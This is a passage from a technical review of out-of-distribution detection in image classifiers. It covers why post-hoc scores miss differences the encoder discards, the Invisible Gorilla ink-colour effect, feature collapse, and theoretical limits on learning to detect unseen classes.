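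COSTARR may still miss a new object next to a familiar one. In the dog and airplane example, if the dog on grass is exactly typical of its class and λ is the logit divided by 10, the dog on grass scores 0.60. The airplane in the background lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.97 but also raises the logit slightly, so the dog in front of the airplane scores 0.63. With a larger change in the third feature, the picture with the airplane would score lower than the dog on grass.

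COSTARR can use only the differences that reach the features. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that training on a narrow range of images can suppress differences before they reach the last layer.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, measure novelty from the image itself. They use a B-cos network, whose calculation for a given image reduces to one set of weights on the pixels. These weights show which parts of the image the network used. The novelty score is one minus the cosine between the weights and the image, so it is high when much of the image did not contribute to the result. They add this score to a familiarity score based on the two nearest training examples.

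The combination averaged an AUROC of 0.953 over eight datasets, compared with 0.938 for the next best method, though it did slightly worse than that method on cars. On photographs of factory faults, the combination reached 0.893 and the next best method 0.864, but a specialised detector reached 0.991. The combination also needs a B-cos network fine-tuned with examples of outliers, so a developer can't add it to an ordinary finished classifier.

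### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In the ink-marked skin photographs, Anthony and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which looks like the lesions, than for black ink. Under the familiarity hypothesis, red ink should be harder to detect, because a new object that resembles a known one activates familiar features. Anthony and colleagues named their finding the Invisible Gorilla effect, after a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene. In later experiments, people were more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembled what they were watching.

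The February 2026 study covers 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, with 11,355 images that the team labelled by ink colour or other artefact. The table gives the AUROC for four scores with a ResNet-18. "Other ink" means green, purple or black. The last score is based on the length of the feature vector.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.698 | 0.687 |
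| Nearest neighbours | 0.857 | 0.701 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| Feature length | 0.751 | 0.529 |

On the real skin photographs, the average gap between lesion-like and other colours was 7.1 percentage points for scores based on hidden features, but only 1.5 points for scores based on the output or the last features. The Mahalanobis score is better than the softmax score at detecting red ink but worse on the other colours, so testing only one colour could lead to choosing the wrong detector. Failing to detect the other colours matters because black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points and purple ink by about 20.

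The red ink result comes from only 22 photographs, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. Anthony and colleagues trained 25 networks, so the result doesn't depend on one training run, but they tested all 25 on the same 22 photographs. The effect is smaller in the much larger sample of colour charts, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.967 for red, orange and yellow charts and 0.954 for the other colours. The effect also depends on which layer the features come from. The study used the best layer for each type of artefact, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

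Two controls make it unlikely that the effect is due only to which photographs happened to contain red. In the first, Anthony and colleagues recoloured only the charts in the photographs. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. The nearest-neighbour AUROC fell in both cases, by 5.4 points for black and 1.7 for the lesion colour, so the editing itself seems to have had some effect on that score.

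The second control is more convincing because it changed the features the network had learned. The team trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, with an average difference of 6.31% between the brightest and the darkest. When the team darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect, by 4.28%. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training.

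These results don't contradict the narrow form of the familiarity hypothesis, which concerns the maximum logit, because the effect was small for output-based scores. They do show that distance scores can respond to something added to an image, since a small ink mark or square usually leaves most of the lesion or heart visible. A plausible explanation is that red ink activates features the network learned for lesions, but in an unusual way, while black ink changes those features less. The network would then respond to new things mainly through features it had learned for familiar ones. Anthony and colleagues didn't measure this directly.

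### High-variance directions and the projection remedy

Anthony and colleagues propose a different mechanism. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to shifts in high-variance directions, so black ink could shift the features further than red ink and still score as more familiar if its shift lies mostly in those directions.

To test this, they found the main directions of variation in the training features and measured how well each one separated lesion-like ink from other ink. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.47) and came from an early layer of one type of network. Some detectors that use separate networks instead of the classifier's features also did worse on the other colours, so this mechanism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

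Their remedy is to remove the five directions that separate the colours best. If the columns of U are these directions, the new features are

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h

They chose the directions using the colour charts and then tested the detector on ink. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for the other colours and from 0.770 to 0.775 for red, which removed most of the gap between them.

This improvement doesn't clearly support the proposed mechanism. Under that mechanism, black ink goes undetected because the score gives too little weight to certain directions, but removing those directions gives them no weight at all. At any one layer, removing directions can only shrink a Mahalanobis distance or leave it unchanged, so the AUROC must have risen because the distances of ordinary images shrank more than those of inked images. This suggests that the removed directions mostly added noise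 to the scores of ordinary images.

The remedy also needs careful tuning. Removing ten directions instead of five reduced the AUROC to 0.537 for red ink and 0.594 for the other colours. For XOOD-M, another distance-based detector, removing even five reduced the AUROC on red ink from 0.808 to 0.685. Choosing the directions also requires pictures of artefacts in several colours, so a developer must already know to prepare for differences in colour.

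## Why a score cannot report what the model has not represented

A robot dog has the outline of a real dog but a metal surface. Suppose the cat and dog classifier receives a picture of a robot dog and the detector accepts it. The fault could be in the encoder, the last layer or the score, and each needs a different repair.

### Where a difference can go missing

The table shows how three invented networks process a real dog and a robot dog. The first feature measures how dog-like the outline is, and the second measures how metallic the surface is. Network A has only the first feature.

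| Network | Features of real dog | Features of robot dog | Cat and dog logits, real dog | Cat and dog logits, robot dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| B | 2, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| C | 2, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 | −4, −2 |

In network C, the metal lowers both logits by 5. The largest softmax probability stays at 0.88, but the energy score falls from 3.1 to −1.9. The logits still contain the difference, so softmax probability misses it only because it is a poor choice of score. The Mahalanobis score has a similar problem when irrelevant feature directions outweigh the useful ones.

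In network B, the last layer gives the metal no weight, so no score that uses only the logits can separate the two pictures. A distance score can separate them, and COSTARR was designed for such cases.

In network A, the encoder has discarded the information about the metal. Both pictures therefore have the same features, the same logits and the same value of any score computed only from these. The network is unaware of the difference because its representation does not contain it. A better score can fix detection in networks B and C, but not in A unless it uses something other than these features.

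All three networks call the robot dog a dog with 88% probability, so the classifier's answer doesn't reveal which failure has occurred.

### The argument and its proof

The case that post-hoc detectors must sometimes fail in the way network A does has three premises:

1. Training keeps what separates the known labels and discards much of the rest.
2. Some OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only in what training discarded.
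3. A post-hoc score depends on the input only through the network's representation.

If all three premises hold, no post-hoc score can separate those OOD inputs from ID inputs. The premises are empirical, but the conclusion follows from them by a short proof.

The score can be written as S(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) is the representation. The function g can be arbitrarily complex and can use stored training data.

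1. Suppose h(x) has the same distribution for ID inputs as for OOD inputs.
2. Then g(h(x)) also has the same distribution for both, because g treats equal representations equally.
3. Draw one ID input and one OOD input at random, and call their scores A and B. Since A and B have the same distribution, P(A > B) = P(B > A).
4. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so it equals P(A > B) + ½P(A = B). The probabilities of A > B, B > A and A = B add up to 1, so the AUROC is exactly ½.

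By the same reasoning, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of these OOD inputs. Combining several scores doesn't help, because the combination is also a function of h(x).

The result degrades gradually if the two distributions are only nearly the same. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of feature vectors. At any threshold, the share of ID inputs accepted can exceed the share of OOD inputs accepted by at most δ, which gives

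AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/2

With δ = 0.1, no score can do better than about 0.595.

Step 1 requires the OOD features to match those of the ID inputs as a whole, so matching a single class is not enough. Suppose robot dogs have exactly the features of real dogs, but half of the ID pictures show cats. A score that flags everything dog-like ranks every cat as more in-distribution than the robot dogs but cannot separate real dogs from robot dogs, so its AUROC is 0.75. In general it is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of ID inputs in the class that the OOD inputs match. Such a detector is useless in practice because it flags every real dog. It is more informative to compare the OOD inputs only with the known class they match, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the score.

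### An encoder that learns to drop a variable

A small linear model shows how training can produce network A. It is a simplified form of one that Yang and colleagues give in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Describe each picture by two numbers. The outline u is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The shininess v varies a little around zero among real pets and has nothing to do with the label. The encoder computes a single feature, h = cu + dv, and the last layer multiplies it by w to get a logit for "dog". Training minimises

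average of log(1 + exp(−y · w(cu + dv))) + (λ/2) · (w² + c² + d²)

where y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

Shininess doesn't help predict the label, so any non-zero d adds noise to the logit and raises both the average loss and the penalty. Training therefore sets d to zero. The best values of the other two weights are equal, with c² = log(1/λ − 1). If λ is 0.1, both are about 1.48, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for every real dog.

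A robot dog with u = 1 and v = 5 has a feature value of 1.48 and a probability of 0.90, the same as a real dog. Its softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are therefore also the same. A detector that measured v directly would separate the two perfectly.

Dropping v helps with classification. A dog with a wet, shiny coat is still a dog, and this network labels it correctly. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes ignoring features irrelevant to the task as both a strength of classifiers and a practical obstacle to estimating uncertainty from hidden activations. Developers want the network to ignore fog and wet fur but register metal, and the labels "cat" and "dog" don't specify this.

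### The label blindness theorem

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves a more general result for networks trained without labels. These networks learn from an artificial task, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph. The theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero exactly when a and b are independent.

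Suppose an input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the answer t to the training task depends only on x₁. Suppose also that training finds a representation z that keeps everything relevant to t and minimises

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; t)

The first term penalises information that z retains about the input, and the second rewards information that helps with the task. The theorem states that I(x₂; z) = 0, so the representation contains no information about x₂.

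A short version of the proof starts by splitting the information that z keeps:

I(x; z) = I(z; t) + I(x; z | t)

The last term is the information z keeps beyond the answer to the task. The term before it is fixed, because z must keep everything relevant to t. Minimising L therefore makes the last term zero, which is possible because z could equal t, for example. Since x₂ is independent of t, any information z kept about x₂ would be part of that term, so z keeps none.

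Yang, Yu and Desell tested this idea by holding out a quarter of a dataset's classes as OOD and training on the rest, so the ID and OOD images differ little except in class. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training and score | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, largest softmax probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Matching altered copies, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
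| Predicting rotation, nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |

A network can match two copies of a portrait by recognising the person, regardless of their expression. Consistent with this, a map of the pixels that mattered to one such network showed no strong response around the eyebrows and mouth.

The theorem was proved for unlabelled training, so applying it to an ordinary classifier is an inference. The algebra still holds if t is the known label. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) extended the result this way to classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite images. They proved that the representation contains no information about the features that identify the domain, provided those features are independent of the ones that determine the class.

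Both theorems make the very strong assumption of ideal compression. Under it, a cat and dog classifier would keep only each training picture's label, so every training dog would in effect have the same features. Real networks keep far more information about each picture.

The independence assumption may also fail. The labelled classifier in the table reached an AUROC of 0.708 on expressions it had never been trained on, probably because the mouth shapes that separate happiness from anger also help distinguish surprise. Training on labels for known classes can preserve some of the information that distinguishes an unknown class.

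The theorems also don't cover values that never occur in training, because the loss L depends only on training inputs and can't determine how the encoder responds to anything else. This didn't matter in the linear model, where a weight of zero removes the effect of every value of v. But a deep network could not respond to the slight variation in shininess among real pets and still respond strongly to bare metal. Extending the theorems to unseen values requires assuming that the encoder treats those values like the ones it was trained on.

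### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, an encoder gives dissimilar inputs nearly the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two known classes that form separate clouds of points on a plane. After training, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane almost onto a single line and placed a point far from both clouds on top of one of the classes.

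Their main subject is deep kernel learning, which replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. Its training objective includes the penalty

log |K + σ²I|

where K records how similar the features of each pair of training inputs are, and σ² is the amount of noise. This penalty falls as the features bunch together, so training directly rewards collapse. One such model labelled 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498. An ordinary softmax classifier has no such penalty, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary classifiers collapse.

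The remedy that van Amersfoort and colleagues tested is to make the encoder roughly preserve distances:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different two inputs are, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs from having the same features, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. With this constraint, the AUROC rose to 0.959. The two models also used different network designs, which may account for part of the gain. Another deep kernel model reached 0.876 without the constraint.

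Choosing d is itself difficult, because raw pixels are a poor guide to the kind of difference that matters and nobody has a formula for it.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compares this distance constraint with another remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. Even with reconstruction, some features unrelated to the labels collapsed completely. The distance constraint reduced collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

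*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a way to rule out collapse. If an OOD input has exactly the same features as an ID input, any estimate of the training features' density must be the same for both. So if the density estimates for a set of OOD inputs don't overlap with those for ID inputs, none of the OOD inputs has collapsed onto an ID input. Overlap is weaker evidence for collapse, because very different features can have the same density.

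According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), feature collapse makes OOD detection from high-level representations impossible. This is true when the collapse is complete, but a low AUROC for one score doesn't establish that it was, since another score might still separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones using the same features.

### Dogs shown to a network trained on cats

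Li and colleagues looked for differences between inputs that ordinary classifiers fail to represent. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled about 95% of its test pictures correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats in a plot of the two main directions of variation. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

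Networks trained on all ten classes can tell most cats from most dogs, so the pictures contain the information needed to separate them. When a network is trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks, fur or a face is probably enough to identify a cat, so training does not reward the network for preserving what distinguishes cats from dogs.

This fits the argument well but doesn't prove that the network had not represented the difference. The plot shows only two directions, and the cats and dogs may differ in others. The Mahalanobis score is also only one function of the features.

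Li and colleagues tested larger networks more thoroughly. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID features from OOD features, and measured its AUROC on held-out examples of both. A real detector could not be built this way, because the oracle is trained on examples of the OOD data it has to detect. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet against new object classes, textures and photographs of species. The oracle still made clear errors on the harder OOD datasets. Errors fell slowly with larger pretrained models, but even ViT-G/14 DINOv2 had an error above 5% on the new object classes.

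The oracle is linear, so a nonlinear score that uses the same features could beat it. The oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC is therefore not a strict limit, although Li and colleagues call it "irreducible error" for any method that uses these features. Suppose a single feature is close to 0 for all ID inputs, close to −1 for half of the OOD inputs and close to 1 for the other half. A linear score in that feature has an AUROC of about 0.5, while distance from 0 separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly. The Mahalanobis score is also nonlinear, so it could in principle beat the oracle. But in Li and colleagues' test of scale, the best of six existing scores was consistently below the oracle across the twelve models.

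The oracle can also make the features look better than they are. In the three-class experiment, if dogs had exactly the same features as cats and the three known classes were equally common, an oracle could reach an AUROC of 0.83 by flagging every input with those features. With a thousand equally common known classes, OOD inputs whose features matched those of one class could give an AUROC of 0.9995. The oracle would then seem nearly perfect even though the features did not separate the unknown class from its closest known one. Training an oracle to separate each unknown class from its nearest known class would be a better test of awareness.

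### Real networks keep more than the labels need

The first premise is partly true of real networks, and how far it holds depends on the training pictures. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues measured how many directions the features of a ResNet-50 effectively use after training on a single domain. Their measure is

effective rank = exp( −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + …) )

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the features' total variance in each main direction. If the variance is spread evenly over m directions, the effective rank is m.

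On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of known classes. Although the network has 2,048 features, the effective rank was about 5 for colon tissue with six known classes and about 8 for satellite images with seven. For photographs of rocks, it was about 62 times the number of classes, because pictures of the same type of rock vary so much. Starting from richer features didn't prevent compression, as the effective rank of a DINOv2 network declined while it was fine-tuned on a single domain.

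Features with low effective rank can still extend outside their main directions. Yang and colleagues also measured how much of each feature vector lay outside those directions, and on average OOD inputs had more there than ID inputs in 38 of 40 training runs. Their theorem bounds how well distance scores can do, but it is informative only if OOD inputs have little outside the main directions. They therefore don't rule out that some score could recover the difference.

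*Domain Feature Collapse* shows how much can survive. The table gives the FPR95 for a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue. The study computed FPR95 with OpenOOD, which defines it as the percentage of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. Random guessing gives 95% under this definition too.

| OOD images | Largest softmax probability | Energy | ReAct | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
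| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 3.1 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 38.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 27.7 |
| Textures | 96.1 | 98.5 | 74.2 | 13.2 |
| Held-out tissue types | 59.1 | 61.0 | 39.0 | 40.8 |

On textures, the softmax and energy scores did no better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis score made few errors on the same network, so the network's features did represent the difference between textures and the training data. On chest X-rays the ranking of the scores was reversed, which suggests a poor choice of score.

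Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns such figures into a minimum amount of information. If ID and OOD images are equally common and a detector has the error rate e, the features must contain at least

I ≥ 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits about which group an image belongs to, out of a possible 1 bit. For the Mahalanobis score on textures, the two error rates are 5% and 13.2%, so e is 9.1% and I is at least 0.56 bits. Under ideal compression it should have been zero.

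The inequality also implies that if the features contained only 0.1 bits of information about a difference, any detector of that difference would be wrong at least 31.6% of the time. This extends the theorems to a realistic case, in which a network keeps so little of this information that it can support only an unreliable detector.

A poor result, however, doesn't set an upper limit on I. The softmax score fails on textures, but the features could still contain anywhere from no information to a full bit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure mutual information directly, and that a detector may fail because it uses the available information badly.

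### Most unknown objects differ in several ways

The second premise requires OOD inputs that differ from the training data only in features that training discarded. An airplane rarely meets this condition, because it also lacks familiar features such as fur. The familiarity hypothesis and the unawareness argument are therefore compatible. A network can fail to represent an airplane's distinctive features and still lack the evidence it would normally have for a dog.

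Unknown classes from the same source as the training images come much closer to the condition. Yang and colleagues point out that a collection of diseases assembled today can't include diseases that appear later. A slide of a new disease could come from the same scanner, with the same stain and mostly the same tissue, and differ only in details that the model never needed to tell the known classes apart.

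*Beyond the Class Subspace* compares the two situations. The ResNet-50 figures are average AUROCs over the eight single-domain datasets.

| Score | Images from other domains | Held-out classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.810 | 0.730 |
| Energy | 0.817 | 0.729 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.722 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.912 | 0.724 |
| ViM | 0.908 | 0.737 |

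The choice of score matters for images from other domains, where the distance scores recover differences that the logits have lost. For held-out classes, all five scores are within 0.02 of each other, although they work in very different ways. The features may contain only a limited part of the difference, or all five scores may share a weakness. The study didn't train an oracle on these features to distinguish between these explanations.

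Even here the AUROC is well above 0.5. Complete unawareness of a class is probably rare. Partial unawareness is more common, where only some members of the class are indistinguishable from a known one. An average AUROC does not show this. If 40% of an unknown class had exactly the features of ID inputs and the detector perfectly separated the other 60% from ID inputs, the AUROC would be 0.80, yet no adjustment to the score would help detect the 40%.

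### Scores that use earlier layers or gradients

The third premise depends on what counts as the representation. Most scores use the network's final features, but a post-hoc detector can also use values from earlier layers. Those layers may contain differences between inputs that later layers remove, though once a layer has dropped a difference, the layers after it can't restore it.

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a mouse shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. In the middle layers, the mouse's features are still far from a cat's. In the last features, most of that distance is gone, and the network labels the mouse "cat".

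Their method chooses a layer using only ID images. For each layer, they calculate the share of total feature variance that lies within classes, and treat the layer as collapsed if that share is below 0.2. Among the other layers, they choose the one where assigning each image to the nearest class mean gives the highest accuracy. They then compress that layer's values and fit a new probabilistic model to them, without changing the classifier's weights. They report that this detects OOD inputs as well as or better than several methods that require retraining.

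Gradients can also contain information that the last features lack, depending on which weights they refer to. With the usual loss, the gradient for the last layer's weights w_k is

(p_k − q_k) · h

where q_k is the target probability for label k. It depends only on the features and the probabilities, which themselves depend on the features. A score that uses only this gradient is therefore still a function of h, and the proof applies to it.

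The gradient for an earlier weight, by contrast, can depend on a feature the encoder ignores. In the linear model, the gradient of the loss for the predicted label "dog" with respect to d, the encoder's weight on shininess, is −(1 − p) · w · v, where p is the probability of "dog" and v is the input's shininess. It is zero for a real dog with v = 0 and about −0.74 for the robot dog with v = 5. The gradient depends on v because it measures how the loss would change if the encoder started using shininess. A post-hoc score could use this gradient to flag the robot dog without changing any weights.

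The proof applies to any set of values a score uses. If those values have the same joint distribution for ID and OOD inputs, the AUROC is 0.5. Each added layer or gradient makes that condition harder to meet. In the extreme case, a detector could use the pixels, which contain every visible difference between a real dog and a robot dog.

They also contain every difference in lighting, pose and background, and we can't tell from the ID data which of these will matter. This probably explains why adding features from earlier layers made the Mahalanobis score so much worse in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Those layers contain at least as much information as the last features computed from them, but the score could not separate the useful part from the rest.

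## What has to be added before unseen classes can be detected

A detector that uses the pixels avoids the encoder's limits, but it still has to learn which differences matter. If it learns from ID data alone, it has examples from only one side of the boundary it must find. Theorists have shown that ID data can be enough only with an assumption about how OOD inputs differ from them, regardless of the model or its computing power. Developers often supply that assumption by using a network trained on far more than the known classes.

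### Two worlds with the same training data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define what it means to learn the task. In simplified form, a detector's risk is its share of wrong decisions:

R = (1 − π) · R_in + π · R_out

Here π is the share of inputs that are OOD, R_in is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, and R_out is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. A "world" is one combination of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a value of π. Detection is learnable over a set of worlds if some algorithm, given n ID examples, comes within ε(n) of the lowest risk that any detector in its family can achieve. The margin ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows and be the same for every world in the set.

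Ordinary classification can meet this standard without any restriction on the data. Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection can't, and the simplest reason is overlap. Suppose ID inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2, and OOD inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 3. A number between 1 and 2 could be either. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting these numbers gives a risk of 5% and flagging them gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, the risks swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so more training data can't help an algorithm choose between accepting and flagging.

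AUROC doesn't depend on π, but the same difficulty arises. Suppose half of the ID pictures show cats and half show dogs. Consider two worlds with the same training pictures. In the first, every OOD input looks exactly like a dog, and in the second, every OOD input looks exactly like a cat. A score that ranks cats above dogs has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, while a score that treats cats and dogs alike has an AUROC of 0.5 in both.

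Fang and colleagues also considered worlds in which no input can be both ID and OOD, since overlap may seem an unfair test when nobody could say which label is right. Detection is still not learnable over all such worlds if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, as ordinary neural networks usually do. The VC dimension measures how many inputs the family can divide in every possible way. The proof also assumes that, for any given input, some detector in the family can flag it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept.

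Separation isn't enough, as an example with a million possible pictures shows. In world A, all of them show dogs, and the OOD inputs come from elsewhere. In world B, a random half show dogs and the other half show an animal the classifier has no label for. A training set of 1,000 different dog pictures could come from either world. A detector that accepts the remaining pictures is right in world A but accepts every unknown animal in world B. A detector that flags them all catches the unknown animals but also flags almost every new dog.

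If the number of possible inputs is finite, an algorithm could eventually memorise every image of a dog. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this case if the family of detectors is flexible enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which is too many for the result to help in practice.

Real photographs aren't a random mixture. A new picture of a labrador resembles the labradors in the training set, and a detector can use that resemblance. But this also requires assuming that nothing outside the known classes looks as much like a labrador.

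Fang and colleagues state this requirement exactly for a more realistic case, in which an algorithm must handle only a finite number of ID distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector comes close to the lowest possible error on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The condition restricts which OOD inputs can occur, so a developer can't verify it from ID data.

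### A minimum gap or a smooth density

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for natural assumptions that make detection possible. They distinguish two standards:

- Detection is uniformly learnable if a fixed number of ID examples brings the risk within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every world under consideration.
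- It is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm can reach the same accuracy in every world, but the number of examples it needs has no common limit.

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it can produce inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that disjoint ID and OOD supports don't guarantee even non-uniform learnability, however flexible the detectors are. If π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, no algorithm can have an expected risk below π(1 − π) for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% risk from accepting every input.

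The positive results rest on the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It considers every world that could have produced the training examples, and accepts an input only if the input lies outside the OOD support in all of them. The procedure therefore never accepts an OOD input, provided the real world is among those considered. The remaining step is to show that it doesn't flag too many ID inputs.

Suppose that the OOD support is always more than a known distance τ from the ID support. A detector can then safely accept any input within τ of a training example. With training examples at 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0 and τ = 0.3, it accepts everything from 0.7 to 1.7 and from 2.7 to 3.3. It flags 2.2, which may well be ID, but further training examples gradually fill such gaps. This detector applies a threshold of τ to the unnormalised nearest-neighbour score with k = 1.

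A known gap τ makes detection non-uniformly learnable. If the ID region also has a known maximum size, detection becomes uniformly learnable, though the number of examples needed may be enormous. A region 10τ wide in each direction holds 10 cells of width τ on a line, 100 on a plane, and 10^2,048 in the 2,048-dimensional feature space of a ResNet-50. This is a worst case, because real features vary mainly in far fewer directions.

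A smooth density can replace the gap. The condition, called Hölder continuity, is

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

with known constants C and γ. Suppose the OOD density f meets it with both constants equal to 1. Since the supports are disjoint, f is zero at every training example, so at a distance r it can't exceed r. On a line, the interval within 0.1 of one training example then contains at most 1% of the OOD inputs. An algorithm can accept small regions around its training examples and still keep the risk low. If the ID density is the smooth one, the algorithm can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high enough.

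The table gives the main results for inputs described by two or more numbers. A convex region contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| Known minimum gap | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth density with known constants | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
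| Disjoint supports and a convex ID region | No | No |
| The same, with an ID distribution that has a density | Yes | No, even if the ID region has a known maximum size |

Convexity is a poor assumption for photographs, because averaging the pixels of a cat picture and a dog picture gives a double exposure. A gap is more plausible, and the theorem helps explain why distance scores can work. But the developer has to know τ in advance and can't learn from ID data how close the nearest unknown class is.

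The distance measure must also separate unseen classes from known ones. A robot dog may be far from every real dog in pixel space but have the same features as a real dog in a network that ignores metal. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Their theorems also cover the worst world in each set, whereas nobody picks a benchmark to defeat one particular detector.

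### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Some detectors estimate p_in(x), the density of the ID data, and flag inputs where it is low. Even a perfect estimate would not settle which inputs are OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD is

P(OOD | x) = π · p_out(x) / (π · p_out(x) + (1 − π) · p_in(x))

For a given π, this depends only on the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), and ID data say nothing about its numerator.

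In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is therefore exp(2x − 2).

| Input x | ID density | Ratio | P(OOD) if half of inputs are OOD | P(OOD) if 0.1% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 0.242 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
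| 3 | 0.0044 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 5.2% |

The inputs −3 and 3 have the same ID density, so a density detector gives them the same score, even though −3 is almost certainly ID and 3 is likely to be OOD. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the reverse would be true.

Ranking inputs by ID density gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio only if p_out is equal everywhere. A density detector therefore works as if OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the resulting ranking depends on how the inputs are represented. Suppose x is the brightness of a picture, from 0 to 1, and its density is 2x, so bright pictures have the highest density. If brightness is recorded as x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and all pictures rank equally. If it is recorded as x⁴, the density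 is 1/(2x²), and dark pictures have the highest density.

All three scales carry the same information, so Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer on each. Density methods don't. The ratio of p_out to p_in does, because a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor. Treating pixels as the natural scale for pictures doesn't fix density methods, because images spread evenly over all possible pixel values look like static, which is a poor model of foxes and airplanes.

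Real density models fail in ways that fit this analysis. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, describe a model trained on CIFAR-10 that gave photographs of house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10's own test images. Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on ImageNet and used its training loss as the detection score. It did reasonably well on photographs of species but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them. Li and colleagues also trained density models of several sizes on photographs of faces. As the models fit the faces better, they eventually got worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

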